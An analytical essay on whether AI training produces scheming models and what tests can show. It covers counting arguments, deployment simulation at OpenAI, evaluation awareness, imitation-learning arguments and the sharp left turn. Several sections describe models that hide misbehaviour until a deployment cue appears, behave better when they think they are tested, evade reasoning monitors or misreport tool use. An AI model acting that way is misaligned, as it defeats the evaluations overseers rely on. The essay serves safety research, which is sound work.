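The three-bit example works the same way. Suppose every program is a string of six bits, each mention of a variable takes one bit, and the computer ignores any bits left over. Then "output *a*" fixes one bit and leaves five free, so 32 programs compute it. The functions with three mentions have 8 programs each, and the function with six mentions has one. If all 49 programs are equally likely, the shares are those in the table.

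By this method, good generalization supports Hubinger's position because it is evidence for the preference for short algorithms that his argument depends on. But it doesn't show whether schemers are more common. A later commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay suggests they are, because a helpful program has to specify "the goal is helpfulness" in full, while a schemer's program can stop at "the goal is" and use whatever bits come next as its goal.

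We can make the comparison explicit. Suppose specifying the intended goal takes *g* bits, the additional machinery for scheming takes *s* bits, and any setting of the free bits gives a schemer some goal. Then

$$\frac{\text{number of schemer programs}}{\text{number of honest programs}}=2^{\,g-s}$$

If *g* is 30 and *s* is 20, there are about a thousand schemers for every honest program. If *s* is 40, the ratio is reversed. Nobody knows either number for a neural network. Pretraining may make *g* small, because the model already has a concept of helpfulness. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires matters more than the simpler goals it allows.

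Hubinger's usual version of this count uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. Belrose objected that no physical computer can run it and that it works nothing like gradient descent. Hubinger agreed that it is wrong in many ways and said one should replace it with the closest approximation to deep learning that still permits theoretical reasoning. Belrose proposed using a mathematical description of very wide networks with random weights. Hubinger welcomed this kind of count but said it is hard to connect to properties like deception, and neither carried it out.

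### Bad minima and random weights

Gradient descent changes parameters, so it makes sense to count parameter settings or, when parameters are continuous, measure the volume they fill. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but had a test accuracy below 53% on a task where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though many of the bad solutions lay close to its path. The network could represent solutions that fail on new data, but ordinary training did not produce them.

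*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), where the experiment comes from, explains this by volume. It estimates that the regions around good solutions are at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around bad ones. The difference in width looks modest, but it compounds across parameters. With 242,000 parameters, a region 10% wider in every direction is 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume.

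Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested whether volume alone is enough for good generalization. They drew all the weights of a small image classifier at random and repeated this until the classifier fitted the training data. Because this takes very many attempts, they used two classes and 2 to 32 training images. They reported test accuracy comparable to gradient descent's. In their slides, they add that this holds when they compare networks with similar loss after rescaling the weights, and that gradient descent would otherwise do much better.

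*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found that the comparison had put gradient descent at a disadvantage. The starting weights were so large that the loss was tiny as soon as a network classified the training images correctly, and learning then nearly stopped. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, average test accuracy was 82.8% for random sampling and 83.6% for gradient descent, but gradient descent reached 96.3% with standard starting weights. Random sampling was therefore clearly worse than properly initialized gradient descent, but far better than the 50% expected from a random draw among all functions that fit the 16 images.

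*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) extended the comparison to ten classes and up to 600 training images. It used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, and a method from statistical physics that estimates how many weight settings have a given accuracy without trying them all. The results for the basic network, which has about 76,000 parameters, were as follows.

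| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the data increased. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias matters more as data increase. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), the solution a network reaches by training on all 60,000 digit images also fits any 600 of them, but training on those 600 alone never finds that solution, probably because such solutions fill too little volume. Volume therefore makes terrible solutions less likely but doesn't favor the best ones.

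The effect also depends on how the network's parameters determine its function. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that Chiang and colleagues' results disappear with an architecture designed to have no bias toward simple functions.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a theorem about random draws from all the parameter settings that fit the training data. If a network of width *w* and depth *d* can explain the data, then a random fit from a larger network of width *W* and depth *D* has an error rate on new inputs of at most roughly *wdWD*/*n*, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here *n* is the number of training examples. For a 10-by-3 network inside a 1,000-by-10 network, *wdWD* is 300,000, far below the larger network's roughly 9 million weights. As with the six-bit programs, the result holds because there are very many ways to build a small network into a large one. The theorem also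 depends on the truth being simple, since the bound is weak if no small network explains the data.

All of these results concern the number of wrong answers given by small networks, mostly image classifiers. None of them includes an estimate of the volume of parameter settings that produce a scheming model.

### Replies to the overfitting comparison

Carlsmith distinguishes two readings of the comparison. On the first, the argument is that hazy counting is a bad way to reason, because it would have given substantial weight to overfitting. Carlsmith accepts that it would have, but doesn't think giving overfitting that weight would have been unreasonable before anyone had seen the evidence.

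To illustrate this, Carlsmith returns to Bob, who now lives in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. We know only that he ate out on Saturday, so a Chinese restaurant seems a good guess. Then we learn that Bob went golfing the week before, although the city has a thousand movie theaters and only a hundred golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to a movie, but that should hardly change our guess about his dinner.

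On the second reading, the absence of overfitting is evidence that training actively disfavors schemers. Such evidence would be like learning that Bob went out of his way to find Mexican food in another city full of Chinese restaurants. Carlsmith finds this version of the argument more interesting but says it needs a property that training favors and schemers lack. Similar behavior on training and test data isn't such a property, since a schemer pursues the same goal on both. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but it may favor schemers.

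Another reply, from a commenter on the essay, was that networks avoid overfitting today because people spent years finding techniques to prevent it. On this view, it was reasonable to expect overfitting before those techniques existed, and developers may now be at that stage with scheming. The history only partly supports this, since the image classifier in the random-label experiment generalized well from true labels even without regularization. Researchers could also see overfitting on a held-out test set and keep trying until it went away. The same trial and error would be harder with scheming, because a schemer would try to do well on the tests.

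### "Many ways to perform well in training"

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, made a similar case in a memo published in March 2024. Turner argued that both counting arguments count the wrong things. Repairing them would require estimating how much of the parameter space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. Turner thought the existing versions provided practically no evidence that pretraining followed by light fine-tuning from human feedback would produce a schemer. The memo explicitly excluded training meant to make a model agentic and autonomous. Developers now train agents on long tasks with reinforcement learning, so the memo's conclusion doesn't cover an important part of current practice.

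The counting idea is still used. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a short answer to why an AI would steer toward anything other than what its developers trained it for: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay objected that the counting idea would also rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis, and assistants that follow instructions in languages missing from their instruction data. Another commenter replied that unwanted generalizations still vastly outnumber wanted ones after each is weighted by any reasonable estimate of how likely networks are to learn it, but gave no estimate.

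In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges goes further and claims that this intuition has always been at the core of the position of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. Gyges compares it to the creationist argument that a working protein is too rare to arise by chance. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing them at random, and AI developers likewise start from human data and earlier models. The comparison is fair to claims that a good outcome is "vanishingly unlikely" simply because the space of minds is so large. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that several goals can fit the same training data, just as several functions can.

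A commenter on the LessWrong post about Bertrand's paradox imagined picking the weights of an enormous transformer at random, and expected only a tiny fraction of the superintelligent models this produced to be friendly. The post's author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet legs are common among intelligent animals because evolution selects for them. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it provides less the more the counting method differs from how developers train real systems. We don't know how hard it is to set up training so that safe goals become as common in AI systems as legs are in intelligent animals.

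### Why good test results do not count against a schemer

Belrose and Pope's comparison succeeds against unweighted counting. In the addition example, a function drawn uniformly from those that fit the training data would almost certainly fail on new problems, but trained networks don't. The strict version of Carlsmith's argument depends on training picking goals more evenly than it picks functions, and nobody has given a reason to think it does.

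The comparison with overfitting doesn't show that training disfavors schemers, because a competent schemer can pass tests that an overfitted network would probably fail. Suppose someone gives scheming a probability of 10% and then learns that the model does well on held-out data from the same source as its training data. This result makes overfitting unlikely, since an overfitted network would very probably have done badly. But a competent schemer would do well about as often as an honest model, so the probability of scheming stays at about 10%.

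Belrose and Pope offer direct reasons to think that training disfavors schemers. One is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. This argument is weaker now than it was in early 2024, because models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The other reason is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer has to change its behavior abruptly on a subtle sign that it could succeed. But language models already learn abrupt changes where the training data call for them. For example, adding "not" to a question can reverse the answer. The tendency toward smooth functions would count against schemers only if noticing an opportunity to scheme were harder to learn than such distinctions. Belrose and Pope left the detailed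 case for a later essay.

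## What tests can say about deployment under the i.i.d. assumption

Good results on held-out data can't distinguish a competent schemer from an honest model, but tests can still put an upper bound on how often a model fails in use. This requires the test cases to be a random sample of the cases the model will handle after release. The i.i.d. assumption also requires training data to resemble test data, which matters for a different reason and isn't needed for this bound.

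### Matching training to tests, and tests to use

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah separated the two halves in a 2020 online discussion of a proposal by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano wanted to use a neural network for forecasting without trusting it to generalize from the past to the future. In the simplest version, people study the past data and write forecasts for a random sample of the questions that matter. The network learns to predict what these people would write, then answers the remaining questions. People do the generalizing from past to future, and the network only answers more questions from the pool that supplied its training examples.

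Hubinger doubted that training and deployment data are ever truly i.i.d., because deployment happens after training and a model might notice the difference. The standard example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody had found at the time. A model could behave well until it sees the factors, which would show that its training is over. Testers can't reproduce this signal because they don't know the factors.

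In Hubinger's view, the safety benefit comes from people checking outputs at random. If the model can't predict which outputs they will check, the checked ones are a fair sample of all its outputs. Shah replied that this is an ordinary validation set, since it randomly splits the cases that come up in use into checked and unchecked ones. Hubinger still thought it worth noting that the training data don't have to come from the same distribution as those cases.

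They agreed on Shah's framing that matching training data to test data is about capability, because it makes test scores high, while matching test data to deployment is about safety, because it makes those scores informative. For example, a model trained on English medical questions may do badly on Portuguese legal questions, but testing it on a random sample of the legal questions will show how badly.

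Hubinger also hoped that people could check a model's answers to questions nobody can answer directly by using a convincing justification from the model in place of the correct answer. Shah objected that this assumes people are convinced only by what is true.

### Three failures in *n*

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of cases, and testers draw *n* cases independently and at random. The probability that they see no failure is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when

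$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* tests without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. More exactly, any higher rate would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time.

This is a theorem, and it holds for any model, regardless of its size or training. Unlike the capacity bounds, it includes no penalty for complexity. It would even hold for a schemer that couldn't tell tests from deployment.

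But the limit is weak for rare failures. A million clean tests put the rate below three in a million, which still allows an expected 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Three billion clean tests would lower that limit to one expected failure. Testers would need about 58 billion clean tests to be 95% confident that the chance of any failure in a billion uses is at most 5%.

A commenter on Christiano's proposal described a policy that would take advantage of this. Suppose a model is trained on a million answers and then used for ten million more, and each answer has a one in ten million chance of being catastrophic. The model would have about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. This could happen even if the data were i.i.d. and the model didn't know whether it was still in training. Christiano accepted the point. His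 proposal only secured good average behavior, and he expected rare failures to require something further, such as a form of adversarial training, which uses situations chosen to provoke them.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether 3,000 failures in a billion uses are acceptable depends on what each failure does. Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so people care only about average behavior over a period long enough to collect new data and retrain the model. Translating restaurant menus is an example. A setting is high-stakes if a few bad decisions could do irreversible harm before anyone can respond, as when an agent controls a power grid.

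Random checks after the fact work well when stakes are low. If reviewers check one output in a thousand, about a thousand failures will happen for each one they catch, whatever the failure rate. A thousand mistranslated menus are a nuisance, and retraining can fix the problem. On the power grid, even one failure may be unacceptable, so reviewers would have to check every dangerous action before it took effect.

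The same test results can therefore support a strong safety case for one use of a model and only a very weak one for another. Average results are useful evidence when harms are small and add up, as in most current uses of chatbots. Arguments about catastrophe concern high-stakes cases, for which average results are weak evidence.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

Before release, nobody has a random sample of the conversations a model will have. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI approximate one with conversations that users had with the previous model, a method they call deployment simulation. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep each conversation up to that message, and let the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model then labels the replies for known kinds of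 misbehavior. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast of how often that misbehavior will occur. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies so the researchers can check the forecasts.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It excludes business accounts, API use, the coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files. It tracks 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to be working in the background.

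They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, and covers nine of the content categories. The other assumes the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the previous one.

When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where the prompts provoked no failures in any model and so gave no direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16. Across all 20 categories, including those without challenging prompts, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the changes of at least 1.5-fold.

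Across 60 combinations of category and model, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation with the actual rates of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

The simulation also failed its main test. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that it would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than the previous model's rates would. They scored each forecast by how improbable the observed counts would be if the forecast were correct. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (*p* = 0.66). The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

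| Category | Previous model | Simulation | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools, but it did not outperform the old rate on fabricated facts or calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. For calculator hacking, the simulation's forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while the old rate was too low by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

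The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. The old rate is a good predictor when little has changed. But developers don't know beforehand which categories will change, so they can't use this split to decide when to trust the simulation.

The simulation did better against challenging prompts, beating them in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). However, the researchers don't count this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the prompt-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were not strictly made in advance either. The researchers improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the model's release, though before any of them had looked at the outcomes.

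### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can miss because people start having different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in conversations from its own release. Any remaining difference from the real rate must then come from the environment, and most of the largest errors came from there. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the environment errors came mainly from software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed that software.

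In this study, tests failed to match deployment mainly because of the test setup, and much less because users had changed. That is encouraging, since engineers can fix a test setup. But the models followed one another within months and had similar uses. The paper warns against treating the results as evidence about a sudden change in what models can do.

The deployment distribution also changes over time. The rate of a typical misbehavior varied more from week to week under the same model than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, may explain part of this weekly variation.

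Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and accounts outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, another model imitated the responses of the agent's tools. The researchers gave this model the original session, the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of these aids, the figure was 11.6%. By September, the method was part of OpenAI's regular safety reporting, since the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section of forecasts from simulated Codex traffic.

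Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so the study also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

Large audits and simulations can also miss rare failures. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. The researchers assumed that they would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, the audit rules out new kinds more common than about 29 in a million. This limit is about seven times the 3/*n* limit, and a new kind just below it could still occur almost 29,000 times in a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic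 failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it.

One suggestion is that testers sample more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correct the results for the oversampling. This could make the same number of tests much more informative, but only if testers have some idea where failures are likely.

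### Why more tests cannot fix evaluation awareness

When failures are rare, more tests always help, even if the number needed is impractical. More tests may not help with evaluation awareness. If a model can tell that it is being tested, the 3/*n* rule bounds its failure rate only in tests, and its failure rate in deployment may differ. The model described earlier, which sabotages its work only on a cue, never fails in a test without the cue, however many cases the test has.

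Test results can misrepresent deployment even when a model recognizes tests imperfectly. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It correctly classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests, and mistook 5.4% of the real conversations for evaluations. Suppose a model with these rates misbehaved in one out of every 1,000 conversations that it took to be real, and never in the others. It would then misbehave in at most 1.1 of every 100,000 test conversations, but in about 95 of every 100,000 real ones. A larger test of the same kind would measure the test rate more precisely but wouldn't reduce this gap.

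This illustration probably overstates what models notice while they work, because the researchers asked GPT-5.2 directly. But its reasoning also showed signs of awareness without prompting. In the two groups of alignment tests, 62% and 76% of samples contained "metagaming" (reasoning about how graders or overseers will respond), compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The obvious signs of a test were exam-style questions and requests for a file with a name like "solution.py".

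Simulated deployments came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all of the study's three measures of awareness. Building tests from real conversations therefore removes most of the cues that GPT-5.2 picked up. It can't remove a cue that depends on information that isn't available yet, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On 500 chat transcripts, 24 of the models distinguished tests from real use better than chance. The best scored 0.714 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.819 in earlier work. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. A tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

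Much of this skill was sensitivity to format. On prompts where a benchmark-like format was no longer correlated with being an evaluation, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well before dropped to about chance. Yet on a different set of prompts, a simple classifier could identify evaluations almost perfectly from the models' internal activations, even after rewording had ruined the models' own answers. A model's stated guess is therefore a poor measure of the information it has.

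Nayan and colleagues also added short framings to 200 harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. Average compliance was 18.0% without a framing, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. In one model, calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points. The drop under grading fits the usual worry that models behave better when observed, and the paper describes benchmark results as an optimistic upper bound on safety. But benchmarks could also understate safety, because a model that takes a test for a harmless fiction may behave worse in it than in real use. The framings also change what the request means, so some of the effect may have nothing to do with recognizing tests.

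Only one of the 15 correlations between the different measures of awareness was significant. It showed that models better at spotting tests were less swayed by the framings (−0.79). A single awareness score therefore can't be used to correct the results of a safety test.

These open models are much weaker than frontier models, in which evaluation awareness appears to be growing. According to the news site Forkast, the testing organization Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November system card, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, but its results on most alignment tests were similar to the older model's.

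Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he concludes from the similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground. He may be right, but the same scores could come from a model that is as well aligned as its predecessor or from one that is less well aligned and recognizes more tests. OpenAI makes a related concession in the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card, which says that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be read alongside the findings on awareness.

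Counting how often models mention being tested also has a limit, because a lower count could mean either that models are less aware of tests or that they have stopped writing down their suspicions. Comparing behavior before and after release, as Williams and colleagues do, avoids this ambiguity for common failures, but it comes too late for a failure that does irreversible harm the first time it happens.

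### The argument from imitation

One reassuring argument tries to do without tests for catastrophic behavior. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction.
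2. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one.
3. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.
4. So it will probably not do this.

The third step depends on the i.i.d. assumption. Training and held-out tests measure how well a model imitates people on average, in contexts like those in the data. This average can hide rare bad behavior, as in the earlier examples. A model that matches human behavior perfectly, except for a one-in-a-million chance of doing something no person would do, has almost the same average loss as a perfect imitator, but it would do such a thing about a thousand times in a billion uses.

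Cohen and Hutter could give a strong reply to the worry about random errors. One strange action would not amount to a takeover, which would require a long series of competent actions that no person would take. If each action had an independent probability of one in a million, a plan of 100 such actions would have a probability of 1 in 10^600.

However, the steps may not be independent. After the first inhuman action, the model is in a context that no person produced, and held-out data don't measure how well it imitates people there. The i.i.d. assumption therefore must hold for the contexts the model's own actions create as well as for the original prompts. Otherwise, the argument depends on how training generalizes to new kinds of situations.

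Much of the paper considers whether something inside the model could also link the steps. In one version, a part of the network has its own goal and passes on accurate imitations during training so that it can act later. Cohen and Hutter reply that the network would already contain a part that computes what a person would do. The scheming part would only approve that result during training, so they expect gradient descent to gradually remove it or repurpose it. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive. They also argue that a scheming part would have no reason to form beliefs about a world that continues after the current computation. Both arguments are claims about inductive bias and have the same uncertainties as other arguments about which solutions training tends to find.

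Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't cover the frontier models that people use. Cohen and Hutter set apart reinforcement learners, which choose actions to maximize reward. Once developers train a model by reinforcement learning, an action that no person would take is no longer an error if it earns a higher reward. Pretraining has also moved away from purely imitating people. Anthropic, for example, includes text from other models in its data.

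Part of the argument might still hold if reinforcement learning changed the pretrained imitator only slightly. Developers can penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's responses and the imitator's. But a small divergence still allows large changes in rare behavior. If the imitator gives a certain kind of response with probability *p*, the minimum divergence for a new model that always gives it is log(1/*p*). With a divergence of 10 nats for a whole response, the new model could always do something the imitator did once in 22,000 times.

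The argument gives developers a reason to prefer imitation to reinforcement learning where either would work. But its central premise, that training penalizes every departure from human behavior, is no longer true for agents trained with rewards on long tasks.

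## Behavior outside the training distribution

If the mix of cases changes after testing, the 3/*n* limit no longer applies, though a weaker one may still hold. The tests provide no limit for kinds of cases they left out.

### Bounds under distribution shift

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that a model fails in situation *x*, and let *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) be that situation's share of the tests and of later use. If no situation is more than *w* times as common in use as in testing, then *q*(*x*) is at most *w* times *p*(*x*) everywhere. Summing over all situations gives

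$$\underbrace{\sum_x q(x)f(x)}_{\text{failure rate in use}}\;\le\; w\,\underbrace{\sum_x p(x)f(x)}_{\text{tested failure rate}}$$

For example, suppose 90% of the questions used to test a legal assistant are in English and 10% are in Portuguese, but in use the split is even. Portuguese questions are then five times as common in use as in testing, so *w* is 5. If the model fails on 1% of English questions and 4% of Portuguese ones, its failure rate is 1.3% in testing and 2.5% in use, while the bound is 6.5%. The model would reach the bound only if all its failures were on Portuguese questions.

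Long inputs almost never recur word for word, so testers have to group them, for example by language. The bound then holds only if the test cases in each group are a random sample of that group's cases in deployment. Any sign that a conversation is real is also part of the situation, so a model that can tell evaluation from deployment may be in a situation that no test contained.

In that case *w* is infinite. If new kinds of situation make up a share *s* of use, and *r* is the tested failure rate, the best available limit on the failure rate in use is *wr* + *s*, because the model might fail in every new situation. After a million tests without a failure, *r* is below about three in a million. With *w* at 10 and *s* at 0.1%, the limit is 0.103%, and nearly all of it comes from the new situations, so more tests of the old kind would hardly lower it.

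A theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 tries to do better by comparing the two sources of data. It covers yes-or-no classification. For a rule *h* from a class *H*, a source *S* with known answers and a target *T* where people will use the rule,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\big(\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big)$$

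Here ε is the error rate. The middle term measures how much the inputs from *S* and *T* differ, using how often pairs of rules in the class disagree on them. It is the largest difference, over all such pairs, between the disagreement rate on *S* and the rate on *T*. We can estimate it from inputs without answers.

The last term, λ, is the combined error of the single rule that does best on both sources together. The proof compares *h* with that rule. On *T*, *h* can be wrong only where that rule is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on *T* is at most their rate on *S* plus the middle term, and they disagree on *S* only where one of them is wrong.

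Measuring λ requires correct answers from *T*, which the user of the theorem doesn't have. For example, a company might train a filter on one forum's rules and use it on a second forum, where people write the same kinds of posts but the moderators judge half of them the opposite way. If the filter makes no errors on the first forum, the first term is zero, and the middle term is also zero because the posts look the same. The filter's error on the second forum is 50%, and λ accounts for all of it.

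The middle term is also a problem for large networks. If a class can fit any labeling and the two sources share no inputs, the class contains two rules that agree on all of *S* and disagree on all of *T*, so the middle term is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Guarantees against adversarial inputs don't solve this problem, because they cover only the changes listed in a threat model, such as small changes to an image's pixels. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory (Zhao, 2026), points out that natural distribution shift may not fit such a threat model.

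A missing bound doesn't mean the model will fail, just as a vacuous capacity bound doesn't. In the earlier example of two rules that fit the same three inputs, the straight line's answer at input 3 is correct if the true relationship is a straight line.

### The claim that models only interpolate

Taken literally, the reassuring claim that learned systems only interpolate means that each new input lies inside the region that the training inputs enclose. With many features, new inputs almost never do. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with 10,000 independent features. A new example has a 999/1001 chance of falling between the lowest and highest training values of any one feature, but only about a two-in-a-billion chance of doing so for all 10,000. Features of real images are not independent, so the true figure is higher, but classifiers can clearly work without every new photo lying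 inside the enclosed region.

People who make the claim more often mean that models recombine patterns from their training data. That may be true, but it hardly limits what models can do. If a proof has 20 steps and each is one of 1,000 familiar moves, there are 10^60 possible sequences. Most are worthless, but a system that can tell good partial results from bad ones can search for a useful sequence that nobody has written down.

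In November 2026, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The conjecture had long been open, so the model could not have copied a proof from its training data. The theorem implies that, for yes-or-no questions about data, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer on most random inputs. The proof checker Lean has certified the result, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, reports that human experts have worked through the proof and understood it.

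The interpolation argument therefore doesn't establish a general limit on competence. But mathematics is an unusually favorable case, because a proof checker determines whether each attempt is correct and a failed attempt has few consequences. Someone trying to take over an institution gets slow, ambiguous feedback, and a failed attempt may alert others. The proofs don't show that models could do well under those conditions.

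Models also still fail at much easier tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across a family. Yet they solved every family when they had several tries to get at least one right answer, so they were able to answer the prompts, but not reliably.

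Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The rates also overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues looked for failures that people would find absurd and kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had made an error on it. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

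The proofs and the exam contradict the idea that performance falls steadily with distance from the training data. A model can find a proof that no one has written before and still miscount coffee mugs. How dangerous this unevenness is depends on the task. A plan of 100 steps, each with a 98% chance of success, works 13% of the time if one error ruins it. If the model can detect its errors and try again, the same error rate may matter very little.

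### The sharp left turn

If models can be competent in new situations, it matters what they will try to do there. A common pessimistic claim is that capabilities generalize further than alignment, so that outside its training distribution a model remains skilled but no longer acts on the values its developers wanted. In 2022, Nate Soares gave the name "sharp left turn" to a dramatic version in which a system's abilities begin to improve rapidly in many fields at once, and the methods that had kept it aligned stop working.

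Human evolution is the usual precedent. Natural selection favored whatever helped genes spread, and it produced brains that learn. In a very short time by evolutionary standards, those brains gave people abilities that selection had never favored directly, such as building spacecraft. Their goals did not change to match. People still want sex, for example, but they use contraception, which prevents the reproduction that led selection to favor the desire. By analogy, training may produce a system whose abilities grow rapidly while its goals match the developers' intentions only under training conditions.

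Quintin Pope replied that human abilities took off for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes carry over. Pope roughly estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes over a billion in a 20-year generation. Once culture let people pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learned, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times as fast as evolution could supply it. AI developers don't throw away billions of steps of learning after each small change to a model, so AI has no comparable amount of lost learning to recover.

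Pope also disputes that human evolution is a precedent for goal misgeneralization. Goal misgeneralization involves one trained system meeting new situations, but people born today never learned in the ancestral environment. In machine learning terms, they are new training runs on different data, so the differences between their behavior and their ancestors' are little evidence of how a single trained model will act after a distribution shift.

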